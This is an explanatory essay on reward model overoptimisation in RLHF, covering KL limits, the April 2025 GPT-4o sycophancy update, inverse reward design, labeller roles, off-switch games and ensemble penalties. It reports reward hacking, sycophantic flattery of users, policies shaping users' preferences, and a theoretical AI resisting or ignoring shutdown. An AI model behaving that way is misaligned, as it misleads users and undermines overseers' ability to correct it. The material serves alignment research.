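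### Why KL divergence is an imperfect measure of distance

KL divergence measures how much the probabilities of responses have changed, whether or not the change matters. Suppose the reference policy opens one response in 1,000 with a certain greeting. If training makes the policy always use that greeting and changes nothing else, the KL divergence is 6.9 nats, although the answers are no worse. Now suppose training instead raises the share of responses with a dangerous drug dose from 0.1% to 2%. If nothing else changes, the KL divergence is only 0.04 nats.

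KL divergence also can't be used to compare optimisation methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n sampling, both to improve the gold score and to overoptimise. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal scores from the small reward model. Checking a limit of 2 nats with best-of-n sampling therefore doesn't validate it for reinforcement learning.

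The problem is more serious if the reward model makes enormous errors on a few responses. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose one response in 100 million scores at least 10,000 points too high. A policy that gives such responses once in every 1,000 answers raises its average score by about 10 or more, at a KL divergence of about 0.01 nats, although the other 999 answers are no better than before. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-100-million error would be only about 5.6 points, and the same change would raise the average by about 0.006.

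"Catastrophic Goodhart" proves that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average reward-model score with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model and no gain in true quality. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise true quality without limit. The paper acknowledges that the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

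Their tests suggested that reward models of the time were light-tailed. Scores from one open 7-billion-parameter reward model looked roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses from a language model. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing that a policy could exploit at low KL divergence. Producing the highest-scoring text found 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. But they examined only two reward models, both now old. Even where the worst responses exist, a policy might not find them. Developers can rule out this particular failure by putting an upper limit on the score.

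### Setting a limit and checking it again

A developer can set an optimisation limit by measuring the rise and fall directly:

1. Save the policy at several points during training, or choose several values of n.
2. Ask people to compare its responses with the reference policy's on new prompts, without telling them which is which.
3. Plot the share of wins against both the reward model's score and the KL divergence.
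4. Set the limit at or before the last point where the share of wins was still clearly rising.

About 400 independent comparisons at each point give a margin of error of roughly ±5 percentage points. That is too wide to locate the peak, but setting the limit somewhat below the peak loses little.

The record can then state the limit in a form that others can check. For example, it could read, "PPO from policy version 3, up to 8 nats and a mean score of 2.1, on English chat prompts. At this limit, people preferred the new policy in 61% of 400 comparisons (95% interval 56% to 66%)." A KL coefficient alone does not set a limit, because how far a policy moves also depends on the scale of the scores and the length of training.

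Developers also need to test the reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses from the current policy. This accuracy may fall even if the reward model hasn't become worse. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that Meta's reward model for helpfulness agreed with people on 80.7% of pairs when one response was significantly better, but on only 54.7% when the difference was negligible or the labeller was unsure. If training makes a policy's responses more alike, more pairs will fall into the harder group. Asking labellers how strong each preference is lets developers compare accuracy across policies on pairs with similar preference strength.

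Meta collected preferences for Llama 2 in weekly batches. Before each new round of tuning, labellers compared responses from the latest models, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new kind of response. The developers held back 1,000 examples from each batch as a test set. They also had three people rate answers on a seven-point scale. To look for regressions, they sampled from both the old and new policies in the next batch. They collected about 1.4 million comparisons over five main versions.

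Meta also scored the policies with a second reward model, trained on public datasets, and found no sign that its main reward models had drifted from people's preferences. This was weaker evidence than the human ratings, because the main reward models had also learned from public datasets and could share the second model's errors. Llama 2's lead over ChatGPT was also smaller when judged by GPT-4 than by Meta's reward models.

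Repeated collection should help in theory. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting training over a total distance d into k equal stages, with a new reward model for each, raises the final gold score by b · d · ln k. With a = 1, b = 0.4 and d = 4, four stages would raise it from 1.8 to 4.0. This assumes that each new reward model has the same a and b and that the distances add up, neither of which they tested. The formula must also fail when the stages become very short.

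A more recent example is *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), which describes 15 versions of Meta's models for chatting with AI characters. For each update, the team rebuilt part of the training data from recent user conversations. One reward model guided reinforcement learning, and a second, which compared two responses at a time, helped to choose the version to release. In week-long trials with users, seven of the eight models released after launch increased engagement. Engagement was the stated goal, so these trials don't show whether the conversations were good for the users.

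Some events should prompt a new check even if the policy is still within its stated limit:

| Event | Why the earlier check may not apply |
|---|---|
| The policy starts from a new base model | Its responses differ from those in the test. For its image features, Meta dropped older preference batches in such cases, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) |
| The developer changes the optimisation method | The same KL divergence can mean a different amount of overoptimisation |
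| The developer adds a reward signal or changes the weights | The policy now maximises a total that nobody has checked |
| The product gains new users, languages or features such as memory | The prompts are no longer like those in the test |
| The score rises but human ratings don't | The policy may have passed the peak |
| Testers or users report a change that no test measures | The tests may have a blind spot |

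Exceeding the optimisation limit should also prompt a check. In each case, the developer can label a few hundred responses from the current policy before deciding whether to continue.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By 27 April the company had noticed a problem and changed the system prompt. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

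OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and that memory sometimes makes the effect worse. A statement earlier that week, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much weight on short-term feedback.

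Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The finished model also did well on most offline tests, including tests of behaviour, and in a small trial with users. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but their review did not explicitly cover sycophancy and no release test measured it. The company launched the update because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

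The user trial was less independent than it looked. The measures OpenAI lists for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model trained partly to earn approval should do well on a measure of approval, whether or not its advice is sound. Nie and colleagues considered user signals noisy even after heavy filtering and relied mainly on trained labellers. In the end they used only two user signals, to select training examples.

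OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment. It gives no weights for the reward signals and no experiment that separates the changes, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. It also doesn't report true quality at different amounts of optimisation. The failure may have come from optimising too far, from a worse mix of rewards, or from both.

A reward model record could have revealed several gaps before the launch. It would have listed the thumbs ratings as a new signal and shown that earlier checks of the primary signal did not cover the new mix. It would also have noted that the ratings capture a user's immediate reaction, which may differ from a considered judgement. The list of checks would have had no entry for sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for some time. These gaps would have justified a specific test on the finished model.

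The company could not have predicted from any record how sycophantic the combined changes would make the model, because that required testing them together. A record also couldn't have shown how weeks of flattery would affect users, which a brief trial would miss as well. It would not have settled the launch decision either, because the company already knew its testers were uneasy and gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

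OpenAI's remedies address both that decision and the missing test. The company said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try models before launch, and publish known limitations with each update. It also committed to blocking a launch over issues such as deception or personality, even when user trials look good. It did not specify how strong testers' concerns must be to block a launch.

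## What does it mean to treat a reward model as evidence about preferences?

The thumbs-up ratings in the GPT‑4o update came from users who had just read a reply. A developer can treat a score trained on such ratings as the quantity to maximise, so that a reply scoring 3 is better than one scoring 2 and the policy should produce more replies like it. Alternatively, the developer can treat the score as evidence that particular people, under particular conditions, tended to approve of similar replies. Users approve of both sound advice and flattery, so a high score could reflect either, and a developer who treats the score as evidence has to ask how likely each was to produce the ratings.

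Bayes' rule gives the form of the answer:

P(what people want | judgements, conditions) ∝ P(judgements | what people want, conditions) · P(what people want).

The first factor on the right is the likelihood, the probability of these judgements given particular preferences. The second is the prior and the result is the posterior, as in a Bayesian linear head, but here both describe what people want rather than a layer's weights.

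### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design* for reward functions that an engineer writes by hand. The engineer chooses a reward that makes a robot behave well in the test environment they have in mind. This reward, called the proxy, is good evidence about what the engineer wants in that environment but poor evidence about what they want in situations it didn't include.

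Their likelihood assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work:

P(proxy | true reward, training environment) ∝ exp(k · average true reward of the behaviour that the proxy produces there).

The number k represents the designer's skill. When k is 0, the designer picks a proxy at random, and when k is large, the designer nearly always picks the best one available. Multiplying the likelihood of the designer's choice by the prior and rescaling gives the posterior over true rewards.

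The rescaling is the hard part because it compares the chosen proxy with every proxy the designer could have chosen, and each comparison requires working out how the robot would behave under that proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore approximate it. In one version, the robot works out how it would behave in the training environment under the chosen proxy, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it k times.

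### The lava example

In the main example of Inverse Reward Design, a robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. The designer never thinks of lava, so the written reward gives it a weight of 0, and the training map has none. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the true weight on crossing lava is either 0 or −10, with equal prior probability. On a map without lava, both candidates rate every possible route identically, so the proxy supports them equally and the posterior stays at 50% each. The expected penalty for crossing lava is then 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the robot later finds a shortcut across lava that would otherwise gain it 2, a robot that took the written weight literally would cross, but one that uses the posterior should refuse because the expected penalty is larger than the gain.

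Suppose the training map did contain that shortcut, and the designer could write a weight of either 0 or −10 and chose 0. A weight of 0 sends the robot across the lava, which is worth 2 if lava is harmless and −8 if it isn't. A weight of −10 would have sent it the long way round, which is worth 0 in both cases.

| Training conditions | Chance of writing 0 if lava is harmless | Chance of writing 0 if lava costs 10 | Posterior chance that lava costs 10 | Expected cost of crossing | Take a shortcut worth 2? |
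|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lava on the map | 50% | 50% | 50% | 5 | No |
| Lava on the map, careful designer (k = 1) | 88% | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.004 | Yes |
| Lava on the map, careless designer (k = 0.1) | 55% | 31% | 36% | 3.6 | No |

The written weight is 0 in every row, but the right decision depends on what was on the map and how carefully the designer worked. A robot can't recover either from the weight itself, so its inference needs a written record of both.

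Averaging the candidates gives the cautious answer here only because neither makes lava attractive. With a third, equally plausible candidate that gives lava a weight of +10, the average becomes 0 and the robot takes the shortcut. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning on the average of a distribution over rewards is the same as planning on one fixed reward, which discards the uncertainty. Their robot instead draws a sample of plausible reward functions and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. The drawback is that the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that would have been good, and the researchers expect that it will be necessary to ask the designer follow-up questions.

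Planning for the worst case also needs a common reference point. Adding a constant to one candidate's rewards doesn't change which route scores highest under it, but it can change which candidate counts as the worst. Developers solve the same problem in an ensemble by centring the scores. The robot's average behaviour in training worked best of the reference points that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared.

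The experiments used simulated maps. Training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and lava made up 5% of the test maps. In the harder tests, the robot had no lava detector, only 50 raw measurements whose typical values depended on the terrain. Robots that inferred the true reward entered lava less often than robots that took the proxy literally. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for the target. The designers were also simulated, so the results show that the method helps when its model of the designer is roughly right, but not how well that model fits real engineers.

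### From written rewards to preference pairs

If a reward model's training data has no preference pair contrasting a response that invents a source with one that doesn't, the labels are equally consistent with a reward that ignores invented sources and one that penalizes them heavily. The trained model will still score such responses, just as the robot's proxy gave lava a weight.

The likelihood also carries over, but the usual one leaves out the conditions under which labellers work. Suppose response A looks more thorough than response B, and the developer wants to know whether A is also more accurate, starting from a 50% chance that it is. Labellers with time and reference material pick the more accurate response 95% of the time, so one vote for A raises that chance to 95%. Labellers with two minutes and no references pick A 80% of the time if it is more accurate and 70% of the time if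 it isn't, so one vote from them raises the chance to only 53%. Ten unanimous votes raise it to only 79%, even if the labellers err independently.

The Bradley–Terry model treats votes from the two groups identically. To improve on this, a developer needs the 80% and 70% figures. The developer can estimate them by having ordinary labellers judge, under ordinary conditions, some pairs for which experts have already established the facts. If the results are recorded, later users can recalculate how much evidence the labels provide.

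The method's assumption that the choice leads to good behaviour fits less well. It suits an engineer who writes a reward to produce good behaviour in a known environment, but a labeller sees only two responses and never the resulting policy. The assumption better describes the developer, who trains a policy, reads its outputs and decides to keep the reward model. That decision is a second piece of evidence, and the validated range states the conditions under which the developer made it.

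Inverse reward design also assumes one designer with one aim, while preference labels come from many people who may want different things. It uses a short list of weights, but a reward model has no labeled weight, such as one for lava, that anyone could inspect. Ensembles and Bayesian heads approximate the set of plausible rewards, but they include only rewards that the shared base model can represent. Planning for the worst case would also be too cautious for language, because nearly every long response is new in some respect and some plausible reward would rate it badly.

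### What the labellers' judgements are evidence of

Bayes' rule leaves "what people want" for the developer to fill in. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers give labellers one of three roles, usually without saying which:

- **Extension.** Labellers answer as the designers would if they had time, and the designers can overrule them freely.
- **Evidence.** Labellers supply independent information, either about a fact, such as whether a dose is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find a word offensive.
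- **Authority.** Labellers settle the matter as representatives of the public, like a small legislature. Their votes bind the developer because of whom they represent, whether or not they have found a correct answer.

Each role calls for different recruitment, checks and merging. The last column below applies Coyne's scheme to the reward model record.

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to check the labels | How to merge them | What the record needs |
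|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to reproduce the designers' judgements | Agreement with the designers' own labels | A single verdict is usually enough | Who the designers are, their reference labels, and when they overruled labellers |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement between labellers | A single verdict is usually enough | Qualifications, available sources, error rates on known answers |
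| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know those views well | Neither kind of agreement | Keep the share of votes | Which community, how the developer sampled it, and every vote |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither kind of agreement | The rule needs a justification of its own | How the developer drew the sample, what labellers knew about their power, and any decision the developer set aside |

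In the last two rows, agreement is still worth reporting because it describes how divided people were, but it shouldn't be used as a pass mark. Removing dissenters from a sample meant to represent the public makes the sample less representative.

Coyne finds all three roles in published work. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences, and they screened labellers for agreement with themselves, which is extension. In work from the same year, Anthropic's researchers mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement, which Coyne classes as evidence. A label of "harmful" therefore meant roughly "OpenAI's researchers would object" in OpenAI's dataset and "this person judges it harmful" in Anthropic's.

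Vague instructions can lead labellers to take on different roles within one dataset. A labeller who is told only to check that outputs are "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may apply company policy, personal judgement or a guess at what most people think. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why labellers so often disagree. A mismatch between labellers' stated and actual roles can also mislead the public. If a company says that representative users decided how its model behaves, but its staff overruled them, it will wrongly appear to have shared responsibility for those decisions.

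It can be defensible to treat labels partly as evidence about quality and partly as an extension of the researchers' own judgment. Lv and colleagues hired people who could read long reports critically, which suggests the first, and then required them to match the researchers' answers on practice pairs, which suggests the second. The two are compatible if the labels were meant to track an independent standard of quality. Reporting what happened when a qualified labeller had good grounds to reject one of the researchers' answers would show whether they were.

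Coyne recommends splitting the task by topic and running a separate process for each. Designers could decide the tone of a reply, experts could judge medical doses, and a representative panel could decide whether a model should take sides in a political dispute. Coyne bases this recommendation on philosophical argument and a reading of published reports, and nobody has shown that it produces better policies. Coyne also leaves open how much weight each process should get when they conflict, but says the same three roles apply to that question.

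The annotators' role affects what uncertainty means. An expert's judgment about a dose can be wrong no matter how many colleagues agree with it. A panel with the authority to decide can't be wrong in that sense, but a sample of 50 people who split 60% to 40% could differ from the wider population by about 14 percentage points either way.

### The Bayesian reading of KL-penalised training

Bayes' rule can also describe how the policy learns. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, start from the ideal policy under a KL penalty, which gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). They treat the reference policy as the prior, the exponential term as the evidence and the ideal policy as the posterior. A smaller KL coefficient β makes the scores count as stronger evidence. Training then amounts to variational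 inference, a search for the policy closest to that posterior.

This reading explains why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring response and loses the original model's variety, even if the scores are perfect. The reading also shows that training may fail either because wrong scores make the target wrong or because training doesn't reach a correct target.

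But the posterior is a distribution over responses, not over what people want, and it treats the reward score as exact. Two reward models that give the same scores lead to the same ideal policy, even if one was trained on 200 preference pairs and the other on 200,000. Raising β weakens the update whether the scores are well or poorly supported. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that they took the reward model as given, although it is a proxy that depends on data curation, guidelines and the choice of labellers.

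Adding uncertainty to the formula doesn't automatically make the policy cautious. The developer has to build in caution explicitly, for example by penalizing uncertain scores. If the developer averages the training objective over plausible rewards, only the mean score matters. Averaging the evidence term, exp(r/β), favors uncertain responses. For a normally distributed score r with mean m and standard deviation u, that average is exp(m/β + u²/(2β²)). With β at 0.5 and u at 1, an uncertain response gets about 7.4 times the weight of a certain one with the same mean score.

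The result is also an idealisation. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) doubts that it holds exactly when developers keep the KL divergence small by stopping training early instead of using a penalty. However, the paper regards such results about limiting cases as only suggestive of what happens in practice.

### If the model of the labeller is wrong

Treating judgements as evidence requires a model of how people judge, and nobody has a correct one. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies how much this matters when a system infers people's aims from their actions. In its framework, a person acts on their true reward according to one rule, while the learner assumes another. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward that would have produced the same actions under the assumed rule. The paper examines how different the two rules can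 be before the inferred reward leads to wrong conclusions.

A model that assumes people choose well but with some noise tolerates more mistakes than one that assumes they always choose the best option. Getting the overall amount of noise wrong is one harmless mistake, as *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also finds. With preference pairs, if labellers are twice as noisy as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, every learned score difference is half its true size, but the ranking stays the same. The mistake still affects training, because the developer would have to halve β to get the same policy.

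Other mistakes do more damage. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude that very mild misspecification can cause very large errors in the inferred reward. One example is a wrong assumption about how much people discount the future. Suppose someone chooses an answer that fixes today's problem over one that would stop it recurring. If they were thinking only about today, the choice reveals little about how much they value prevention. But a learner that assumes they considered the whole year will infer that they hardly value prevention.

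Uneven noise can have the same effect on preference labels. Suppose correctness is worth 2 and a pleasant style is worth 1, so a plain correct answer beats a pleasant incorrect one. If labellers respond to style at full strength but to correctness at only a quarter of its true strength, the learned values are 0.5 for correctness and 1 for style, and the pleasant incorrect answer ranks higher.

More labels of the same kind won't fix this. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that a learner which favours the simplest joint explanation can't recover both a person's aims and their way of deciding from a single dataset. The best response is therefore to add outside information about how the labellers decided, such as their time limits, the sources available to them and their results on pairs with known answers. A developer can also fit several plausible models of the labellers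 and check whether the ranking stays the same. These steps reduce the error but don't remove it, and Skalse and Abate don't expect any model of human behaviour to be completely right. Their theorems concern sequences of actions and guarantees across all possible rewards, so they don't show how large the errors are in ordinary preference data.

### When uncertainty runs out

If a system's estimate of what people want may be wrong, a person's objection is useful information. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises this idea with a robot that aims to maximise a person's benefit but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the person decides whether to switch it off.

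Suppose a robot's action is worth +10 to the person with probability 60% and −10 with probability 40%. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows the action's value and always decides correctly, waiting for their decision is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average, because they block the action whenever it would do harm. The robot therefore does best by waiting and leaving the off switch alone.

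With equal stakes like these, the robot should defer to a person only if the person's error rate is lower than its own chance of being wrong. A robot that is 60% sure the action is good defers to anyone who errs less than 40% of the time. At 95% it defers only to people who err less than 5% of the time, and at 100% only to someone who never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the last case in general, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that, with an imperfectly rational person, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Exaggerating the robot's uncertainty doesn't solve the problem, because it makes the robot more willing to defer but less useful.

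*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether it is "a feature" or "a bug" that a system sometimes overrides people. Overriding a confused person can serve that person's interests, but the system may be the one that is confused. In one game from Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), an AI system has a 10% chance of a sign error in its reward function. In half of those cases it ignores an order to shut down and causes a loss of 50, which lowers the average payoff by 2.5. No outcome has a payoff above 2, so no instructions from the person can make the game worth playing. The earlier theorems don't apply because they assume that the system has the right posterior.

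Hard-coding the system to obey the shutdown order made the game worth playing, and one simple set of instructions then yielded 0.9 on average. The benefit disappeared in a version where the system could avoid giving the person a chance to issue the order. Carey concludes that safety should depend on something like one small verified component rather than on the whole prior and reward function being correct.

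*Problem of fully updated deference*, an article from Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues further that a system unsure what people want has a better option than letting them switch it off. It can keep running, learn everything it can from observing them, and then act on its final estimate. If it foresees this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had noted a version of the problem, since in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information.

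Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022). He argued that the system ends up certain of a terrible goal only if its prior ruled out the true one. If its final estimate were wrong by 0.1%, he said, people would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Until it reached that estimate, it would ask before doing anything that wasn't guaranteed to be harmless. Yudkowsky answered that the system stops deferring when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He also thinks that any learning rule people can currently state would settle on an estimate far from what they value. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two disagree about whether a system could end up with a wrong model of people that no evidence would correct.

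A milder form of that outcome is routine for reward models. Another 100,000 labels from hurried labellers would shrink the epistemic uncertainty but leave their bias in place. A reward model doesn't control an off switch, but developers may be tempted to reduce human checks once its uncertainty estimates are low. Carey's conclusion suggests that the optimisation limit, the scheduled human comparisons and the authority to stop training should apply however low those estimates are.

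### Preferences that the system changes

Both inverse reward design and the off-switch game assume that what people want stays fixed while the system learns about it. Carey's definition of his games refers to "static human reward parameters". A policy that interacts with millions of people may change what they want, and later labels are then partly evidence about the policy's influence.

Suppose that when a news-summarising assistant launches, 40% of users prefer the more sensational of two summaries, and that after three months of sensational summaries, 65% do. A developer who retrains the reward model on fresh labels will find that the policy's summaries now match users' preferences better, and could take this as a success. A policy trained to maximise approval over a long period could even earn more approval by making its users easier to please.

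The 65% may mean that users changed their minds or that those who disliked the summaries left. To help tell these apart, developers can record when each label was made, how long the labeller had used the product and how many users had left since launch. A comparison group that never saw the sensational summaries would show how much of the change the policy caused.

Treating labels as evidence raises the question of which preferences should count, but answering it requires a judgement about which influences on preferences are acceptable. People's tastes also change for good reasons, as when a reader learns enough to want more detail, so it would be a mistake to always go back to the earliest labels. Asking users whether they welcome the change gives some guidance, although the policy may have influenced their answer too.

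### Whether preferences are the right target

A deeper objection is that people don't have a stable ranking of outcomes to discover. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander describes spending a day rewriting the same article while cursing the keyboard, and asks whether that reveals a preference for doing so. People want different things at different times, and want things without wanting their consequences. Any method that turns such behaviour into a single reward has to choose which parts to count, and the behaviour can't determine that choice.

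Even a clear preference may be the wrong thing to satisfy. A student may prefer a tutor who hands over the answers, but a tutor's job is to help the student learn. Whether a tutor's reply is good depends partly on the standards of that role, which teachers, parents and students could discuss and agree on. A reward model trained on students' immediate choices would not measure whether replies meet those standards, even if it predicted the choices accurately.

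This objection applies less to treating labels as evidence than to treating scores as the goal, because labels can be evidence about something other than preferences. The students' choices still help show whether an explanation was clear. A test a week later is better evidence of whether they learned, and an experienced teacher can judge whether the reply gave away too much. A record for the tutor's reward model could state the standard the model is meant to serve, then list how each kind of judgement bears on that standard.

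The objection still partly holds, because someone has to choose the standard. Coyne's roles help identify who should choose it, but they don't settle disputes about what a tutor owes a student. A developer who writes "helpfulness" in the record and trains on students' votes has chosen a standard without stating it.

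## How should training and labelling use the uncertainty?

The most direct way to use a reward model's uncertainty is pessimism, which means lowering a score when the uncertainty is high, so that the policy gains less from responses the model may have scored too highly. A developer can also use the uncertainty to decide which responses a stronger judge should check, which pairs people should label next, and when not to use a score.

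### Three ways to combine an ensemble's scores

The five reward models in the earlier example gave response A similar scores, from 1.9 to 2.1. Four of them scored response B between 3.3 and 3.6, but the fifth gave it 0.2. Training requires a single score per response, so developers usually take the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ is a weight they choose.

| Rule | Response A | Response B | Preferred |
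|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.8 | B |
| Minimum | 1.9 | 0.2 | A |
| Mean minus variance penalty, λ = 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.74 | A |
| Mean minus variance penalty, λ = 0.125 | 2.00 | 2.53 | B |

The mean offers little protection against one faulty reward model. If one member scored a page of nonsense at 20 and the other four scored it at 0, the page's mean score of 4 would beat both A and B.

Taking the minimum prevents that mistake as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response, but it discards the other four scores. It also gives lower scores as the ensemble grows. With normally distributed scores, the lowest of five is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of ten is 1.54 below. The variance penalty uses all the scores but adds a weight to tune. Both methods require centred scores.

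### What the 2023 experiments found

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the three rules. Like Gao and colleagues, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. This gold model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version of the data, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate the rate at which human labellers disagree.

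They then trained ensembles of five small reward models that differed only in their random seed. Most experiments used models with 44 million parameters. They optimised a policy with 1.4 billion parameters against each ensemble, using either best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses or PPO for 3,000 steps.

With best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Taking the minimum of the ensemble's rewards or penalising their variance showed no overoptimisation, but taking their mean did when the labels were noisy.

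With PPO, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but didn't stop it on their own. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. With a single reward model, stopping it required a coefficient of 0.2, and the policy improved much less.

Disagreement between the members helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew about 2.5-fold when PPO maximised their mean, but only by about 20% when PPO was also penalised for variance. The policy trained on the mean moved towards responses that some members overrated. Ensembles of four members did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth member improved results little.

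The gold model supplied both the labels and the final evaluation, and some of the labels were then flipped at random, so they contained no systematic bias for all five members to learn. This part of the design favoured ensembles, because none of the three rules can correct a bias that every member shares.

### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami and colleagues derive a single formula that contains all three rules. The derivation asks how bad a response could plausibly be, given the ensemble's scores:

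1. Imagine an adversary who can reweight the members to make a response look worse. Each of the K members starts with weight 1/K, and member k ends with weight q_k.
2. Charge the adversary for moving away from equal weights. The price is β times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones, so the adversary minimises

Σ q_k · r_k + β · Σ q_k · ln(K · q_k).

3. Set the derivative to zero, subject to the weights adding up to 1. The solution is q_k ∝ exp(−r_k/β), which gives more weight to members with low scores.
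4. Put these weights back into the expression in step 2. It simplifies to the effective reward

−β · log E[exp(−r/β)],

where E is the plain average over the members.

5. If the scores are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation u, the average in step 4 equals exp(−m/β + u²/(2β²)). The effective reward is then

m − u²/(2β).

This last line is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). As β grows, changing the weights becomes too expensive for the adversary, and the formula approaches the mean. As β shrinks towards zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, and the formula approaches the minimum. Here are the results for the five-member example:

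| β | A, exact formula | B, exact formula | B, normal approximation | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.98 | 0.36 | −7.83 | A |
| 1 | 2.00 | 1.66 | 1.74 | A |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.55 | 2.53 | B |
| Very large | 2.00 | 2.80 | 2.80 | B |

The adversary raises the dissenting member's weight for B from 20% to 87% when β is 1. When β is 4, it raises the weight only to 36%, and B keeps its lead.

The normal approximation fails when β is small. At β = 0.1, it gives B a score of −7.83, although no member scored B below 0.2. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because a single low score can dominate the exact formula. But the variance estimate from five members is also poor. With its typical error of 71%, B's penalty at β = 1 could as easily be 0.3 as 1.8, a difference large enough to change which response is preferred.

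Setting λ to 1/(2β), rather than copying a weight from another project, makes it easier to keep the penalty in proportion to the reward model's scores. If all the scores double, the mean doubles but the variance quadruples, so a fixed λ makes the penalty twice as large relative to the scores. Doubling β as well leaves the ideal policy unchanged and halves λ, so the penalty only doubles, as the mean does.

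However, the penalty on the adversary doesn't have to equal the KL coefficient, β. Hahami and colleagues equate the two by default for simplicity and say that a developer could use a multiple of β instead. With β at 0.01, the default would set λ to 50, whereas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that a PPO run worked with λ at 0.1. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a tuned λ may compensate for badly calibrated variances. Their derivation doesn't show that the default trains better policies.

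### When to favour uncertain responses

Reversing the signs gives an optimistic version, β · log E[exp(r/β)], which for normally distributed scores is m + u²/(2β). It favours uncertain responses, as does averaging the evidence term in the Bayesian reading of training. With β at 1, the exact formula scores B at 3.24 and A at 2.00.

Optimistic scores suit decisions that someone will check, so a project can use them to choose which responses to label and use pessimistic scores to train the policy. If a developer has a response labelled because it might be excellent and it turns out to be poor, the mistake uses up one label, which then helps correct the reward model. If the developer instead trains the policy to produce that response, the policy learns the mistake and nobody may notice.

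### Changing the size of the update

A developer can also leave the score unchanged and limit how far it moves the policy. Banerjee and colleagues multiply the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score, so making a response more likely incurs a larger penalty when its score is more uncertain.

In an example with three possible responses, the worst response has the most uncertain score. Across 1,000 simulated sets of scores, ordinary training produced a policy worse than the starting one 39% of the time, compared with 0.15% for variance-weighted training. In a simplified version of training, weighting by variance provably never increases this risk if the errors are independent, normally distributed and of known variance. These assumptions rule out errors that the whole ensemble shares.

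Experiments on language models with up to 7 billion parameters compared 80 policies trained with the variance-weighted penalty against 80 trained with the ordinary one, for every combination of policy and reward model. The variance-weighted policies had more consistent true rewards. But the ordinary penalty had a weight of 1, while the ensemble's variances ranged from 3 to 14 on benchmark responses. The variance-weighted version may therefore have penalised all changes to the policy more strongly, and some of the consistency could come from the policies changing less.

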